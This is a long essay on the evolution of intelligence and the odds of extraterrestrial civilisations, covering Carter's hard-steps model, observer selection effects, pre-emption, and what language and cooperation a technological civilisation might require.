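Arold suggests a different obstacle, that human-like intelligence usually harms the animals that start to acquire it. Capuchins are clever and emotionally complex, but they spend much of their time on social activity that gains them nothing, and their most common cause of death is fighting with other capuchins. On some islands in Thailand, macaques have become so good at opening shellfish with stones that they are running out of shellfish. These examples show that intelligence can do harm, but not that the harm stopped these monkeys from developing more human-like intelligence, and both species still use tools.

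Biologists disagree about how much humans differ from other animals. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* presents the difference as mostly one of degree, since tool use, communication and the passing on of learned behaviour all exist in other animals. Conway Morris has come to stress the opposite. In a Tokyo talk described in Smithsonian magazine's *Are Humans Freaks of Nature?*, he said that animals will never match human introspection and abstraction, or understand irony or complex numbers. The article notes that this seems to conflict with his 2003 book, in which he argued that evolution was bound to produce something like humans.

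The two positions are compatible if convergence reliably produces animals as intelligent as crows and dolphins but does not by itself lead to a technological civilisation. That would be awkward for Conway Morris, because his long list of clever animals would then be evidence about the early steps towards civilisation but not the last ones. He still expects human-like aliens and is puzzled that we have not found any ("We should not be alone, but we are"), according to the University of Cambridge article on his later book.

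The dispute over degree is partly about whether to compare individuals or societies. An untrained person alone on an island would mostly make things that a chimpanzee could at least recognise as tools, but millions of people who inherit one another's discoveries can build a radio telescope. A modest difference between individual humans and chimpanzees, in how accurately they copy or how much they can tell each other, could grow into an enormous difference between their societies. Powell's view that cumulative culture depends on unusual contingencies would then explain much of why only humans built a technological civilisation, without requiring a great leap in individual intelligence.

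### Whether the first species shuts out the rest

A species might also be the only one to build a technological civilisation because it was the first. Ecologists call it a priority effect when early arrivals keep later ones from establishing themselves. *A reassessment* applies the idea to several events that seem to have happened only once, and argues that they need not have been improbable. The first living things may have eaten or outcompeted any later ones. Photosynthesis then added oxygen to the air, which destroyed the conditions in which life had begun. The paper borrows the phrase "pulling up the ladder" for such changes.

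Humans could likewise have prevented a second technological species from evolving. We live on every continent, take much of the best land and kill animals that compete with us. If a group of chimpanzees began to plant crops next to a human town, people would stop them long before they had a million years to improve. Mayr's count is therefore much less informative, because if the first technological species always prevents a second, no planet can have more than one at a time, however easily they evolve.

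Human history contains an example of pre-emption. Mayr counted at least 20 civilisations, only one of which developed radio, and took this as another sign that technological civilisation is improbable. Sagan replied that the Aztecs already had an excellent astronomical calendar when Europeans destroyed their civilisation, so no one could find out whether they would have built radio telescopes in a few more centuries or millennia. Cities and writing arose separately in the Americas and Eurasia, but everyone involved belonged to one species. This shows that humans can build civilisations repeatedly, not that other animals would.

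Neanderthals come closer to a test of the writer Robert Wright's argument that our existence prevents other species on Earth from reaching our level. In *Will E.T. Look Like Us?*, Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, replies that Neanderthals had Europe to themselves for hundreds of thousands of years and showed nothing like the progress of the modern humans who displaced them. They didn't build a civilisation even when modern humans weren't there to prevent it.

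But our own species would have failed the same test for most of its existence. On Dornhaus's dates, an observer 60,000 years ago would have seen little in the behaviour of *Homo sapiens* to suggest that it would one day build radio telescopes. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, long after the Neanderthals had died out. The Neanderthals may have needed more time, larger populations or a warmer and steadier climate. Researchers still debate whether modern humans drove them to extinction, so their disappearance could be a case of pre-emption.

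Neanderthals and modern humans inherited large brains, hands and stone tools from a common ancestor, so they were not independent trials. A Neanderthal civilisation would have shown that this ancestor's descendants were likely to build one, but it would have been weak evidence about the descendants of a dolphin or a dinosaur. The Neanderthals' failure to build one is similarly limited evidence. It suggests that even a large-brained human species might not build a civilisation within a few hundred thousand years.

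Shermer also argued that if something like a technological humanoid were close to inevitable, it would have evolved more than once on Earth. Richard Dawkins replied in a letter that Shermer was "leaping from one extreme to the other". An outcome can be unlikely to happen twice on one planet and still happen on many planets. If one inhabited planet in a thousand produced a technological species, nearly every such species would be the only one on its planet, but a galaxy with a million inhabited planets would produce about a thousand of them.

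A more serious limit is that pre-emption works only after the first species has appeared. Suppose that species able to build a civilisation arise once every 10 million years on average, and that the first takes over the planet within 100,000 years. The chance that a second arises during the takeover is about 1%, so we should expect to find just one. But at that rate, the chance that none had appeared in the previous 300 million years, when large animals already lived on land, is about one in ten trillion. Lineweaver makes the same point when he asks who occupied the supposed niche for intelligence 500 million years ago.

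*A reassessment* raises the possibility that an industrial society did exist long ago, since its traces might be hard to distinguish from natural ones. There is no evidence of such a society. A more plausible explanation for the long wait is that the chance of a civilisation arising was not constant. Primate brains have been growing for 55 million years, and grasping hands, large brains and long childhoods may have come together only recently. If so, the wait reflects how slowly these traits accumulated, not how likely a civilisation was once they were in place.

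## What our own existence can show about the odds

Mayr and Sagan both argued from Earth, which is not a randomly chosen planet. Any civilisation that asks how often civilisations evolve will find that one evolved on its own planet, however unlikely that was. This bias is called an observer selection effect, and it arises because evidence can come only from places with observers.

In a large enough universe, civilisations exist whether one planet in ten produces one or only one in a billion billion. In either case, the members of every civilisation find that their own planet produced one. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (Lacki, 2016) makes a similar point, that our being the only species on Earth to build a civilisation fits a probability of 0.01 per planet about as well as one of 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

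Our existence does rule something out. If each of *N* suitable planets has a chance *p* of producing observers, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

By the reasoning in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026), our existence counts only against values of *p*, the odds per planet, below about 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of planets. Lacki puts the number of rocky planets in the observable universe at roughly 10²¹. So we can doubt that the odds are much worse than one in 10²¹ per planet, but we can't be sure of even that if the universe extends far beyond what we can see.

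Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, thinks this ignores good evidence. He compares the origin of life to a person's conception. If the yearly chance of conceiving is 0.85 without contraception and 0.01 with it, and your parents were equally likely to have used it or not, then your existence makes it 99% likely that they used none. It would be odd to object that you had to exist in order to ask. Whitmire says we should likewise consider how probable life on Earth was before it began. He concludes that life probably starts easily on Earth-like planets, with a probability of about 0.91 or more. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) accepts his argument.

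The comparison with contraception has a weakness, because couples with and without it exist in the same world, so most children in that world come from couples without it. Whether life starts easily, however, is a fact about chemistry that holds on every planet at once. If life rarely starts, there are fewer observers, but they all still live on planets where it did.

Some philosophers think the number of observers matters too. According to the self-indication assumption, your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) describe two possible universes, one with 10 civilisations and one with 10 billion. The assumption favours the second by a billion to one. It would favour any bizarre theory just as strongly if that theory implied enough observers. Brewer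 and colleagues show that under a closely related rule, a woman who had spent her whole life in a cell could be 99.9% sure that life starts on more than one suitable planet in a thousand. They take this as a reason to reject the rule.

### Life's early start

The dates of events in Earth's history contain more information about the odds than the fact that we exist. Life appeared early, which may suggest that it starts easily. This evidence is weaker if intelligence usually takes billions of years to evolve once life exists, because observers would then evolve only on planets where life began early.

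Researchers have tried to allow for this with Bayesian analysis, which gives each hypothesis a starting probability, called a prior, and adjusts it according to how well the hypothesis predicts the evidence. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, found that the result depended mostly on the choice of prior. With some reasonable priors, life's early start on Earth was compatible with life being extremely rare. They add that a single case of life with a separate origin would be much stronger evidence than that early start.

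*An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (Kipping, 2020) jointly estimates the rates at which life and intelligence arise. Using the oldest undisputed microfossils, from about 3.5 billion years ago, Kipping found odds of at least 2.8 to 1 that life starts quickly. Counting disputed carbon traces from 4.1 billion years ago as evidence of life would raise this to 8.7 to 1. The odds that intelligence is rare were 3 to 2, only slightly better than even.

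### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from how late we arrived. He argued that intelligent life usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, so most planets never produce it. Earth was about 4.5 billion years old when humans appeared, and the Sun will burn hydrogen for about 10 billion years in total. Carter saw no reason why the pace of evolution, which depends on biology, should match the lifetime of a star, which depends on nuclear physics. If intelligent life usually evolved much faster than stars age, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it usually took about as long, the match would be a coincidence. If it usually takes far longer, the few planets where it does evolve must still produce it before their star dies, and they will tend to do so late, as Earth did.

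To show how unlikely such a match is, Whitmire compares the half-lives of about 3,000 radioactive isotopes with the length of Earth's year. Only 38 of the half-lives are between 0.1 and 10 years. This comparison probably exaggerates the coincidence in Carter's case, because half-lives range from tiny fractions of a second to far longer than the age of the universe, whereas nobody expects a species capable of radio astronomy to evolve from chemicals within a thousand years.

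A hard step is a necessary evolutionary change whose expected waiting time is much longer than the time a planet stays habitable. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, gives the example of rolling two sixes in a row, which is easy in hundreds of throws but hard in a dozen.

Suppose a hard step happens at a constant average rate λ. Over a time *t* much shorter than the expected wait, the chance that it has happened is about λt. If *n* hard steps must happen in a fixed order, the chance that all of them have happened by time *t* is about

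λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × tⁿ / n!

The formula divides by n! because only one of the n! possible orders is the right one. The chance grows as *t* to the power *n*, so with three steps, doubling the time makes success eight times as likely.

Now take only the planets that succeed within their habitable span *T*. The share of them that have finished by time *t* is (t/T)ⁿ, because the rates cancel. The average date of the last step is

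∫₀ᵀ t × (n tⁿ⁻¹ / Tⁿ) dt = nT / (n + 1)

This result also follows without calculus. On the successful planets, the steps fall like *n* random points on a line of length *T*. The points cut the line into *n* + 1 gaps, each with an average length of *T*/(*n* + 1). The last gap is the time left after the final step.

If Earth is average among the planets that succeed, the number of hard steps is the time elapsed divided by the time remaining. Recent models suggest that land plants will die out in 1.0 to 1.9 billion years, when the brightening Sun overheats the planet or carbon dioxide falls too low. Since 4.5 billion years have elapsed, the number of steps is between 4.5/1.9 ≈ 2.4 and 4.5/1.0 = 4.5, or roughly two to five.

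In 1983 Carter assumed that Earth would stay habitable for about another 5 billion years. That made the time remaining about equal to the time elapsed, which suggests one step. He allowed two at most, because if there were three, only one successful planet in eight would complete them in the first half of its habitable span. By 2007 he had accepted that Earth would stay habitable for only about another 1 billion years, and he preferred five steps, or six if life began on Mars.

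*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) points out that researchers introduced the same model in 1953 to explain the appearance of cancer. The power law it predicts has held up for cancer, but cancer researchers can check it against many patients, while Carter had only one planet. If Earth has 1 billion habitable years left and there was only one hard step, 18% of successful planets would finish as late as Earth or later. With twelve hard steps, 9% would finish as early as Earth or earlier, so it is hard to rule out either one step or twelve.

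We also can't tell from the timing how hard the steps were. If three steps each had an expected wait of ten times the habitable span, about one planet in 6,500 would complete them all within that span. If each wait were a thousand times the span, only one in 6 billion would, yet the successful planets would have practically the same timetable. Some requirements don't affect the timetable at all. A planet may get only one chance to meet a requirement, such as forming with the right mass, and never recover if it fails.

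Even the count of hard steps may be wrong. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, modelled six hard steps in which disasters could wipe out early life until it had passed the third. When disasters were frequent, the first three steps had to happen in quick succession, so the history looked as if it had only four hard steps. Researchers who assume that rapid changes were easy could therefore miss some hard steps.

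### Were the steps really hard?

Daniel Mills and three colleagues, in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, challenge the model using Earth's geological history. They examine the five steps that researchers propose most often:

- the origin of life
- photosynthesis that releases oxygen
- eukaryotic cells, the complex cells of animals, plants and fungi
- animals with many cells
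- *Homo sapiens*

Each of these steps seems to have happened once, which fits Carter's model, but they are more evenly spaced than the model would lead us to expect. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two to three times the shortest. The model predicts equal gaps only on average. With five random points on a line, a typical gap differs from the average by almost as much as the average itself. Some researchers have also used even spacing to choose candidate steps, which makes the spacing weaker evidence for the model.

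Mills and colleagues offer other reasons why a step might appear to have happened only once. One is pre-emption, in which the first lineage to take the step prevents others from taking it. Another is that other lineages may have taken it, earlier or in parallel, but died out and left no trace. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired photosynthetic structures from bacteria 90 to 140 million years ago, separately from the ancestors of plants. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If such a group had lived and died out a billion years ago, biologists would probably think that photosynthetic structures had been acquired from bacteria only once.

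If the steps were easy, something else must explain why they took so long. Mills and colleagues propose that each could happen only once conditions on Earth allowed it. Humans need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and open fires need about 88%. Oxygen stabilised near its present level only 420 to 400 million years ago, so no species like ours could have lasted during the first 91% of Earth's history. Eukaryotic cells and animals need much less oxygen, but they too probably could not have appeared until about 2.2 billion years ago, roughly halfway through Earth's history.

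In 2007, Carter had treated the rise of oxygen as a by-product of a hard step, the evolution of sex, which he thought led to more varied life and more buried carbon. Mills and colleagues instead cite models in which oxygen reaches modern levels given enough time after photosynthesis evolves. They and Carter disagree partly about whether the rise of oxygen depended on some unlikely biological event. If it didn't, we don't need hard steps to explain our late arrival, but it is still a coincidence that the chemistry took most of the time before the Sun makes Earth uninhabitable. Mills and colleagues accept that oxygen might rise faster on some planets and too late on others.

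They present their account as an alternative to Carter's, which they say they have not falsified. Telescopes may help decide between the two. If there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. If astronomers find many planets with simple life but hardly any with oxygen, either photosynthesis or the build-up of oxygen is probably difficult.

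### An estimate from the fossil record

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues fixed the number of steps and estimated how long each would usually take, whereas Carter had assumed that the steps were hard and estimated their number. They used up to four transitions: the origin of life, eukaryotic cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence. They spread the prior for each transition's expected time evenly over orders of magnitude, from about five minutes to 10¹⁹ years. They corrected for the selection effect by considering only histories that reach intelligence in time.

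The table shows the probabilities they found that an Earth-like planet's chance of producing intelligent life is above 1%, and that it is above one in 10²⁴. If the chance is below roughly one in 10²⁴, we are probably alone in the observable universe.

| Transitions included | Better than 1%: before → after using the dates | Better than 1 in 10²⁴: before → after using the dates |
|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% → 2.6% | 94% → 68% |
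| Life, eukaryotes, intelligence | 27% → 0.2% | 84% → 30% |
| All four | 18% → 0.03% | 71% → 11% |

The fossil dates make a large difference because they rule out short waits, but they can't rule out long ones. Observers will always find that every transition needed for their existence happened in time, even if it usually takes a trillion years. The probability of extremely long waits therefore depends on the prior, including its upper limit of 10¹⁹ years. With three transitions, that limit would have to fall to about 6 billion years to give even odds that intelligent life has a better than 10% chance of evolving. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such a low limit is unreasonable, because some transitions might require a rare combination of many separate changes. That is possible, but the fossil dates don't show that any transition needed one.

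They also tested the idea that a lack of oxygen caused the delay, so that land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen was high enough, and intelligence could not evolve until there were land vertebrates. The evidence for short waits became much stronger, but over 60% of the probability still went to rates that give intelligence a chance of less than one in 10¹². When they adopted the self-indication assumption, the extremely slow rates disappeared.

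Other estimates depend just as heavily on the prior. Suppose the probability of intelligence on a planet could be anything from 1 down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰, with every order of magnitude equally likely. There is then a 21% chance that it exceeds 10⁻²¹, which is high enough to expect other intelligent life in the observable universe. If the range runs down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the chance falls to 2.1%, even though the evidence about planets is the same. Lacki tries to reduce this problem with a prior based on our uncertainty about how many conditions intelligence requires. He gets an 18% chance that aliens exist in the observable universe, but other assumptions give anything from 1.4% to 47%.

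### What a shared step implies about minds

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues state that their conclusion holds only if intelligent life elsewhere needs transitions like ours. They defend this assumption by arguing that if a much easier route existed, most civilisations would have taken it, and we should expect to find ourselves on it. That would be a reason to think the human route is common among civilisations, even if civilisations are rare.

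An example from Brewer and colleagues helps show how strong this reason is. A woman born in Wales has spent her life in a cell and knows nothing about the populations of Wales and the United States. She starts by treating every possible split between them as equally likely. Learning that she is Welsh should raise her probability that Wales is the larger from 1/2 to 3/4. Her reasoning would be correct, even though the United States is in fact larger. If there are ten possible routes to a civilisation and we know equally little about them, finding ourselves on one raises its expected share from 10% to about 18%. This is a share of individuals rather than civilisations, so a route that leads to enormous populations would look more common than it is.

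Hard steps might also mean that most civilisations evolve by fewer routes. Suppose two routes each have three hard steps, and each step on the second takes ten times as long on average. The second route would produce a thousandth as many civilisations. If all the steps were easy, both routes would usually succeed in time and the difference would matter much less. So if the galaxy is nearly empty, as Carter argued, its civilisations could be less varied than those in the busier galaxy that Mills and colleagues think possible, unless several routes are about equally hard.

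If every route to civilisation requires a certain step, all civilisations will be alike in that respect. For example, if they all need fire, they all need an atmosphere in which things burn. But the first four of the five usual steps do little to determine what kind of mind evolves. Beetles, octopuses and humans all have eukaryotic cells and many-celled bodies, and all depend on the oxygen that photosynthesis supplied.

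Only the fifth step directly concerns minds. *Homo sapiens* itself can't be a requirement on another planet, so the requirement would have to be some ability that our species supplied. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest language in which speakers combine two items into a unit, then combine that unit with others. If every civilisation needs such language, the members of each will be able to build complex sentences, whatever they use them to say.

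## What a civilisation requires of its members' minds, and what it leaves open

Researchers have proposed that a species may need skilled hands, cumulative culture, cooperation among non-relatives and shared attention, as well as language, before it can build a radio telescope. If any of these is necessary, every technological civilisation has it, however varied the minds on other planets are.

Natural selection alone implies much less, because it needs only a population whose members vary, pass on their differences, and leave more or fewer offspring because of them. Evolutionary theory does predict that an organism with many specialised parts can evolve only if something stops the parts from reproducing at one another's expense. All the cells in a human body descend from one fertilised egg and carry the same genes, so a liver cell loses nothing genetically by helping egg or sperm cells reproduce.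 Complex extraterrestrials should likewise consist of smaller living units nested inside larger ones, with something at each level that aligns the units' interests. This structure doesn't require a mind, since oak trees have it too.

### What building a radio telescope takes

Members of a civilisation have to cut, join and shape materials precisely, so they need fine control over objects and senses good enough to guide it. People often assume that this requires hands, but crows make tools with their beaks, and elephants pick up small objects with their trunks. In *Humans in Funny Suits*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, mocks a longer version of the argument for hands, which adds that hands can come only from spare legs and concludes that intelligent aliens must walk upright on two legs.

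The case for language is stronger. Kershenbaum argues in his Quanta Magazine interview that the builders of anything as complicated as a radio telescope must communicate a very large number of ideas. He thinks a communication system flexible enough for that would probably have no limit on what it could express, and so would count as language. The linguist Ian Roberts, quoted in Cambridge Language Sciences' *How different could alien language and intelligence be from ours?*, also thinks a technological civilisation without language is highly unlikely.

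Termites are the best counterexample, because they build on a huge scale without language. According to Universe Today, a mound can be more than 5 metres high and house one or two million termites, which together weigh about 15 kilograms. In a typical year they move 250 kilograms of soil and several tonnes of water. The mound keeps oxygen, moisture and temperature at suitable levels, and the termites farm a fungus inside it that takes up eight times as much space as they do.

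Termites build large mounds without language, but building a radio telescope probably requires it. No termite needs a plan of the mound, because each one responds to local cues, including what others have already built. But the mound's design improves mainly through genetic evolution, which is slow and favours a change only if it helps at once, and half a radio receiver would be useless.

Radio communication might not require a technological civilisation. Ćirković's *Permanence* describes the palaeontologist David Raup's 1987 suggestion that animals on other planets might evolve the ability to communicate by radio. Some fish on Earth already signal with electric pulses. Raup's animals would not form a technological civilisation, since they would grow their transmitters rather than build them, but astronomers who detected their signals might think they had found one.

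The argument that a civilisation needs cumulative culture is that nobody could invent metalworking, glass, electrical theory and electronics in one lifetime. Yet knowledge can also build up without culture. Termites genetically inherit a way of farming that evolved over millions of years. A creature that lived for 100,000 years and forgot very little might work out for itself what humans needed thousands of generations to learn. No known animal comes close to that, and genetic evolution is too slow, so culture is the only known method that is fast enough.

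A civilisation needs a large number of cooperating workers, but whether they are related depends on how the species breeds. Dunér (2014), in *Interstellar Intersubjectivity*, gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb and involved more than 130,000 people. Dunér, a historian of ideas, argues that people can work together on that scale only if they trust one another, so a civilisation needs some kind of ethics to regulate behaviour. Humans have to cooperate with non-relatives partly because human families are small, whereas a termite queen can produce several times 130,000 offspring. Kershenbaum accepts that relatedness, and therefore social life, may work quite differently on other planets.

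Dunér also predicts that a long-lasting advanced society is more likely to be egalitarian than despotic. He argues that equals have more varied relationships and so need richer communication, and that a dictator's orders would take too long to cross interstellar distances. The second argument applies only to a society that has already spread between stars. The Manhattan Project is some evidence against the prediction, because the US Army ran it and most of the workers did not know what they were building.

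That secrecy also bears on Dunér's main proposal, that every civilisation needs intersubjectivity, the sharing of experiences about objects and events. He cites the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors, who divides it into the ability to represent others' emotions, attention, desires, intentions, and beliefs and knowledge. Gärdenfors thinks these evolved in that order. Joint attention means that two individuals focus on the same thing, and in its fullest form each knows that the other is doing so. The psychologist Michael Tomasello argues that infants need joint attention to learn words, because they have to understand that a speaker is directing their attention to something. Adults need it to plan together, especially when discussing something that doesn't exist yet.

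Most Manhattan Project workers contributed to a goal they didn't share, so not every member of a civilisation needs to have the whole project in mind. Still, those workers had to understand their instructions, and somebody had to coordinate the parts. Dunér's requirement therefore seems plausible for at least some members of a civilisation, or for whatever does the planning. He adds that intersubjectivity can take different forms in different species and would not make extraterrestrials think like us.

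### Would alien languages share our grammar?

The linguist Noam Chomsky used to think that human grammar was probably a local peculiarity. His term "universal grammar" refers to the principles that all human languages share because of human biology. In a 1983 interview quoted in Universe Today's *Language in the Cosmos I*, he said that if a Martian language violated those principles, people could not learn it the way children learn English. They would have to study it slowly, as scientists study physics.

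Watumull and Chomsky (2020) argue instead in *Rethinking universality* that any language anywhere would resemble human language in its essentials. They base this on an operation called Merge, which takes two items and forms a set containing both, without changing either. From *rabbits* and *run*, Merge forms {rabbits, run}. That set is also an item, so Merge can combine it with another word to form {saw, {rabbits, run}}, and so on without limit.

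Merge produces groups within groups, and grammatical rules apply to those groups rather than to word order. English speakers turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question by moving the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A rule that moved the first "is" would be easy to state, but no English-speaking child adopts it.

Watumull and Chomsky argue that Merge is the simplest operation that can generate unlimited structure, and that any evolutionary process will come across simple procedures before complicated ones. They support the second claim with an experiment in which Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, and his student Daniel Bobrow ran thousands of the simplest possible computer programs. Most did nothing useful, such as stopping at once, erasing their data or repeating themselves forever. All the rest performed a counting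 operation, and in effectively the same way. Watumull and Chomsky expect evolution to arrive at Merge just as reliably.

However, evolution modifies existing brains rather than trying out programs in order of length, and an operation that takes one line to write down may be difficult to build from neurons. The history of life on Earth also counts against the argument. Watumull and Chomsky quote Conway Morris's view that whatever is possible has usually evolved several times, yet they attribute Merge to humans alone. Some birds combine sounds into longer calls, but Inference's *Babbling Birds* reports that they have nothing like the recursive procedure that builds phrases from words. Perhaps Merge is useful only to an animal that already has a rich stock of concepts to combine. If so, it could be rare among animals but common to all civilisations.

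Watumull and Chomsky contrasted human language with machine-learning systems, which they said would never be genuinely intelligent. Language models have since learned from text to write long, original and grammatical sentences, although nobody built Merge into them. Merge is therefore less likely to be the only way to produce such sentences. But the models learned from sentences written by humans, and training may have given them something equivalent to Merge.

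Other linguists doubt that human languages have much in common. Evans and Levinson (2009), in *The myth of language universals*, find "vanishingly few" universals. They attribute the patterns that do recur to cultural history and the limits of human cognition, which make some solutions more stable.

Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues (2025), in *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses*, tested 191 proposed universals of grammar using data on more than 1,700 languages. A typical proposal is that languages which put the verb after its object, as Japanese does, also put words like "in" after the noun. The team accounted for similarities that come from common descent or from contact between neighbours. Spanish and Italian, for example, have similar grammars largely because both come from Latin. About a third of the universals had statistical support,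 many of them about word order. The team also found that languages tend to change towards the patterns these supported universals describe.

This is good evidence that something pushes human languages in the same direction, but all 1,700 belong to one species. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology treats such patterns as evidence of how humans process and learn language, for example by keeping related words close together. A speaker with a much larger memory might not need to do that, and Watumull himself suggests that aliens could have such memories. So word order is a poor guide to alien grammar, even if Merge is universal.

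Merge also leaves much about language open. Watumull is confident that alien languages would have nouns, verbs and clauses. The linguists Jeffrey Punske and Bridget Samuels are more cautious. They expect only that aliens would combine small meaningful units into larger ones, and they point out that some of their colleagues doubt that even all human languages have nouns and verbs. Speech puts words in a single line partly because we have one vocal tract, whereas signers can express several things at once. In Scientific American's *How Might Aliens Communicate?*, the linguist Elin McCready questions whether aliens would use language for the same purposes as we do. Humans often use language for jokes, fiction and rituals rather than to convey facts.

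### Parallel histories of human civilisations

As well as similar word orders, human societies have independently developed farming, which began in at least half a dozen regions during the past 12,000 years. Several of those regions later developed writing and states.

| Region | Early crops | Early writing | Early states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesopotamia | Wheat, barley | By about 3200 BC | Yes |
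| China | Rice, millet | By about 1200 BC | Yes |
| Mesoamerica | Maize, squash | First millennium BC | Yes |
| Andes | Potatoes, quinoa | None known, but officials later kept records on knotted cords | Yes |
| New Guinea | Taro, bananas | None | None |

The American cases are the most impressive. The ancestors of the Aztecs and the Spaniards had lived apart for at least 15,000 years, yet when the Spaniards reached the Aztec capital in 1519, they found markets, taxes, courts, priests and schools. This suggests that humans with suitable plants and a stable climate are quite likely to invent such institutions.

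But all these societies were human, so the repetition, like the sticklebacks' loss of armour, is closer to parallelism than to convergence. It can't show that different species would arrive at one kind of mind. The cases were also not fully independent of each other. Humans existed for roughly 300,000 years before any farmed on a large scale. Several groups then began within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, so the change in climate probably affected them all.

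Farming has also evolved in insects, whose minds are very different from ours. Some termites, ants and beetles grow fungus for food. A shared institution, even one as elaborate as agriculture, is therefore weak evidence of similar minds.

The same kind of mind can also produce different institutions. The Incas governed millions of people without writing as we know it, and New Guineans farmed for thousands of years without forming states. Mesoamericans put wheels on small clay figures but had no carts, perhaps because they had no large animals to pull them. So we can't infer all of a civilisation's institutions from its members' minds, or infer what their minds are like from its institutions.

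### What the requirements leave open

According to a University of Cambridge article, Kershenbaum would call aliens "human" if they had language, culture and a society like ours, even if they looked quite different. The word can be used that way, but creatures that met all the requirements above could still differ from us in very basic ways.

Colonies, rather than individuals, might do the thinking and planning. When a honeybee swarm needs a new home, scouts inspect possible sites and dance to advertise them. They dance more for better sites, and the swarm leaves once enough scouts have gathered at one site. The swarm makes a good choice although most of its bees have seen none of the sites. If colonies on another planet had become far more capable, each could be a member of a civilisation, as a person is of ours. The colonies might then use language with each other while the individuals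 inside them understood very little.

Genetics affects how far a colony can act as one. With one father, a termite worker shares on average half its genes with a sibling, the same as with its own offspring, so it can do as well genetically by helping its mother to breed. If two fathers contribute equally, half the siblings are full siblings and half are half-siblings, and the average falls to

(0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.25) = 0.375

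The worker's interests then diverge from the queen's, unless helping is much more productive than breeding. A colony therefore behaves like a single agent only under special conditions, but evolution has met them in termites.

Dunér thinks a solitary planet-wide mind, like the living ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, is unlikely because natural selection needs a varied population. That is a good reason to doubt that such a mind could evolve by itself, but it doesn't rule out colonies, which can vary and reproduce, or a civilisation whose members later join together.

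Control could also be spread through one body, as it partly is in the octopus, whose arms guide much of their own movement. An engineer built like that might handle several tools at once without attending closely to any of them. We don't know whether its arms would have goals of their own.

A civilisation's members could rely on almost any sense that gives them enough detail about the world. Dogs rely largely on smell, bats and dolphins hear sounds far too high for us, and many birds see ultraviolet light. Sign languages show that a full human language doesn't depend on sound. Audible's publicity for Kershenbaum's book *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* raises the possibility of a language made of smells, though conversation might be slow because smells linger and drift. Humans can't sense radio waves, but they built radio telescopes to detect them.

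Lifespans could vary enormously too. A bowhead whale can live for more than 200 years, but the common cuttlefish lives for only about two. If a species with a cuttlefish's lifespan spent 20 years building a telescope, ten generations would work on it, and each would have to learn its part within months. Such a species would need either very fast learning or much more inborn knowledge. If individuals lived for 5,000 years, some might remember the invention of writing. Their species could depend much less on books and teachers, but perhaps its oldest members would be reluctant to give up their theories.

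How a species reproduces affects how alike its members' minds are. Yudkowsky argues that sexual reproduction keeps human minds fundamentally similar. Sex reshuffles genes in every generation, so a complicated ability that needs many genes can become reliable only if nearly everyone carries nearly all of them. If an ability needed ten genes, and half the population carried each one independently, only about one person in 1,000 would have all ten. A species that cloned itself wouldn't have this constraint, and could contain several lineages with quite different minds.

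This complicates Dunér's requirement of shared understanding. Yudkowsky suggests that humans predict other people by using their own brains as models, which works because the brains are similar. In a species with several kinds of mind, individuals would need another way to understand one another or have to work mainly with their own kind. If that is difficult, civilisations may tend to arise in species whose members think alike, even though the species think differently from one another.

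### Change after civilisation begins

All these requirements apply to the first builders of a civilisation, who may not resemble its later members. In *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy*, Kershenbaum predicts that intelligent aliens will probably have families and pets, and read and write books, which is more than technology requires. The economist Robin Hanson objects in *A Zoologist's Guide to Our Past* (2021) that this describes humans as they are now. He thinks design will replace natural selection as the source of most lasting traits within the next thousand years, and he expects humans to meet aliens in about a billion years.

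Kershenbaum discusses artificial life and argues that even super-intelligent machines would face competition, mutation and death. Hanson agrees that competition and decay would continue, but points out that Kershenbaum says little in the book about what they would produce without natural selection. Kershenbaum replied that they did not disagree much, and that as a zoologist he had deliberately confined post-biological evolution to one chapter. His argument about a species' past is stronger. Curiosity, communication and storytelling must have been useful to a species long before it had telescopes, so its ancestors probably had them, though its descendants may not keep them.

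Other civilisations could have had a very long time to change their members' minds. Ćirković cites an estimate that Earth-like planets in the Milky Way are on average 6.4 billion years old, about 1.8 billion years older than Earth. An old planet doesn't necessarily have an old civilisation, but a civilisation that began even a million years before ours would have had plenty of time to redesign its members' brains, merge them or replace them with machines.

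Artificial successors could be alike even if their makers were not, for example if there is one best design for a thinking machine. They could also be more varied than their makers, since designers can build things that no sequence of small, useful mutations would produce. Djorgovski (2025), in *Imagining the Alien*, describes artificial intelligence as effectively an alien intelligence that humans have already created, and suggests that it may offer insights into advanced extraterrestrials. Artificial intelligence does show that new kinds of mind can appear within a civilisation. But as evidence about extraterrestrials, it has the same defect as the history of farming, because humans built it and trained it largely on human writing.

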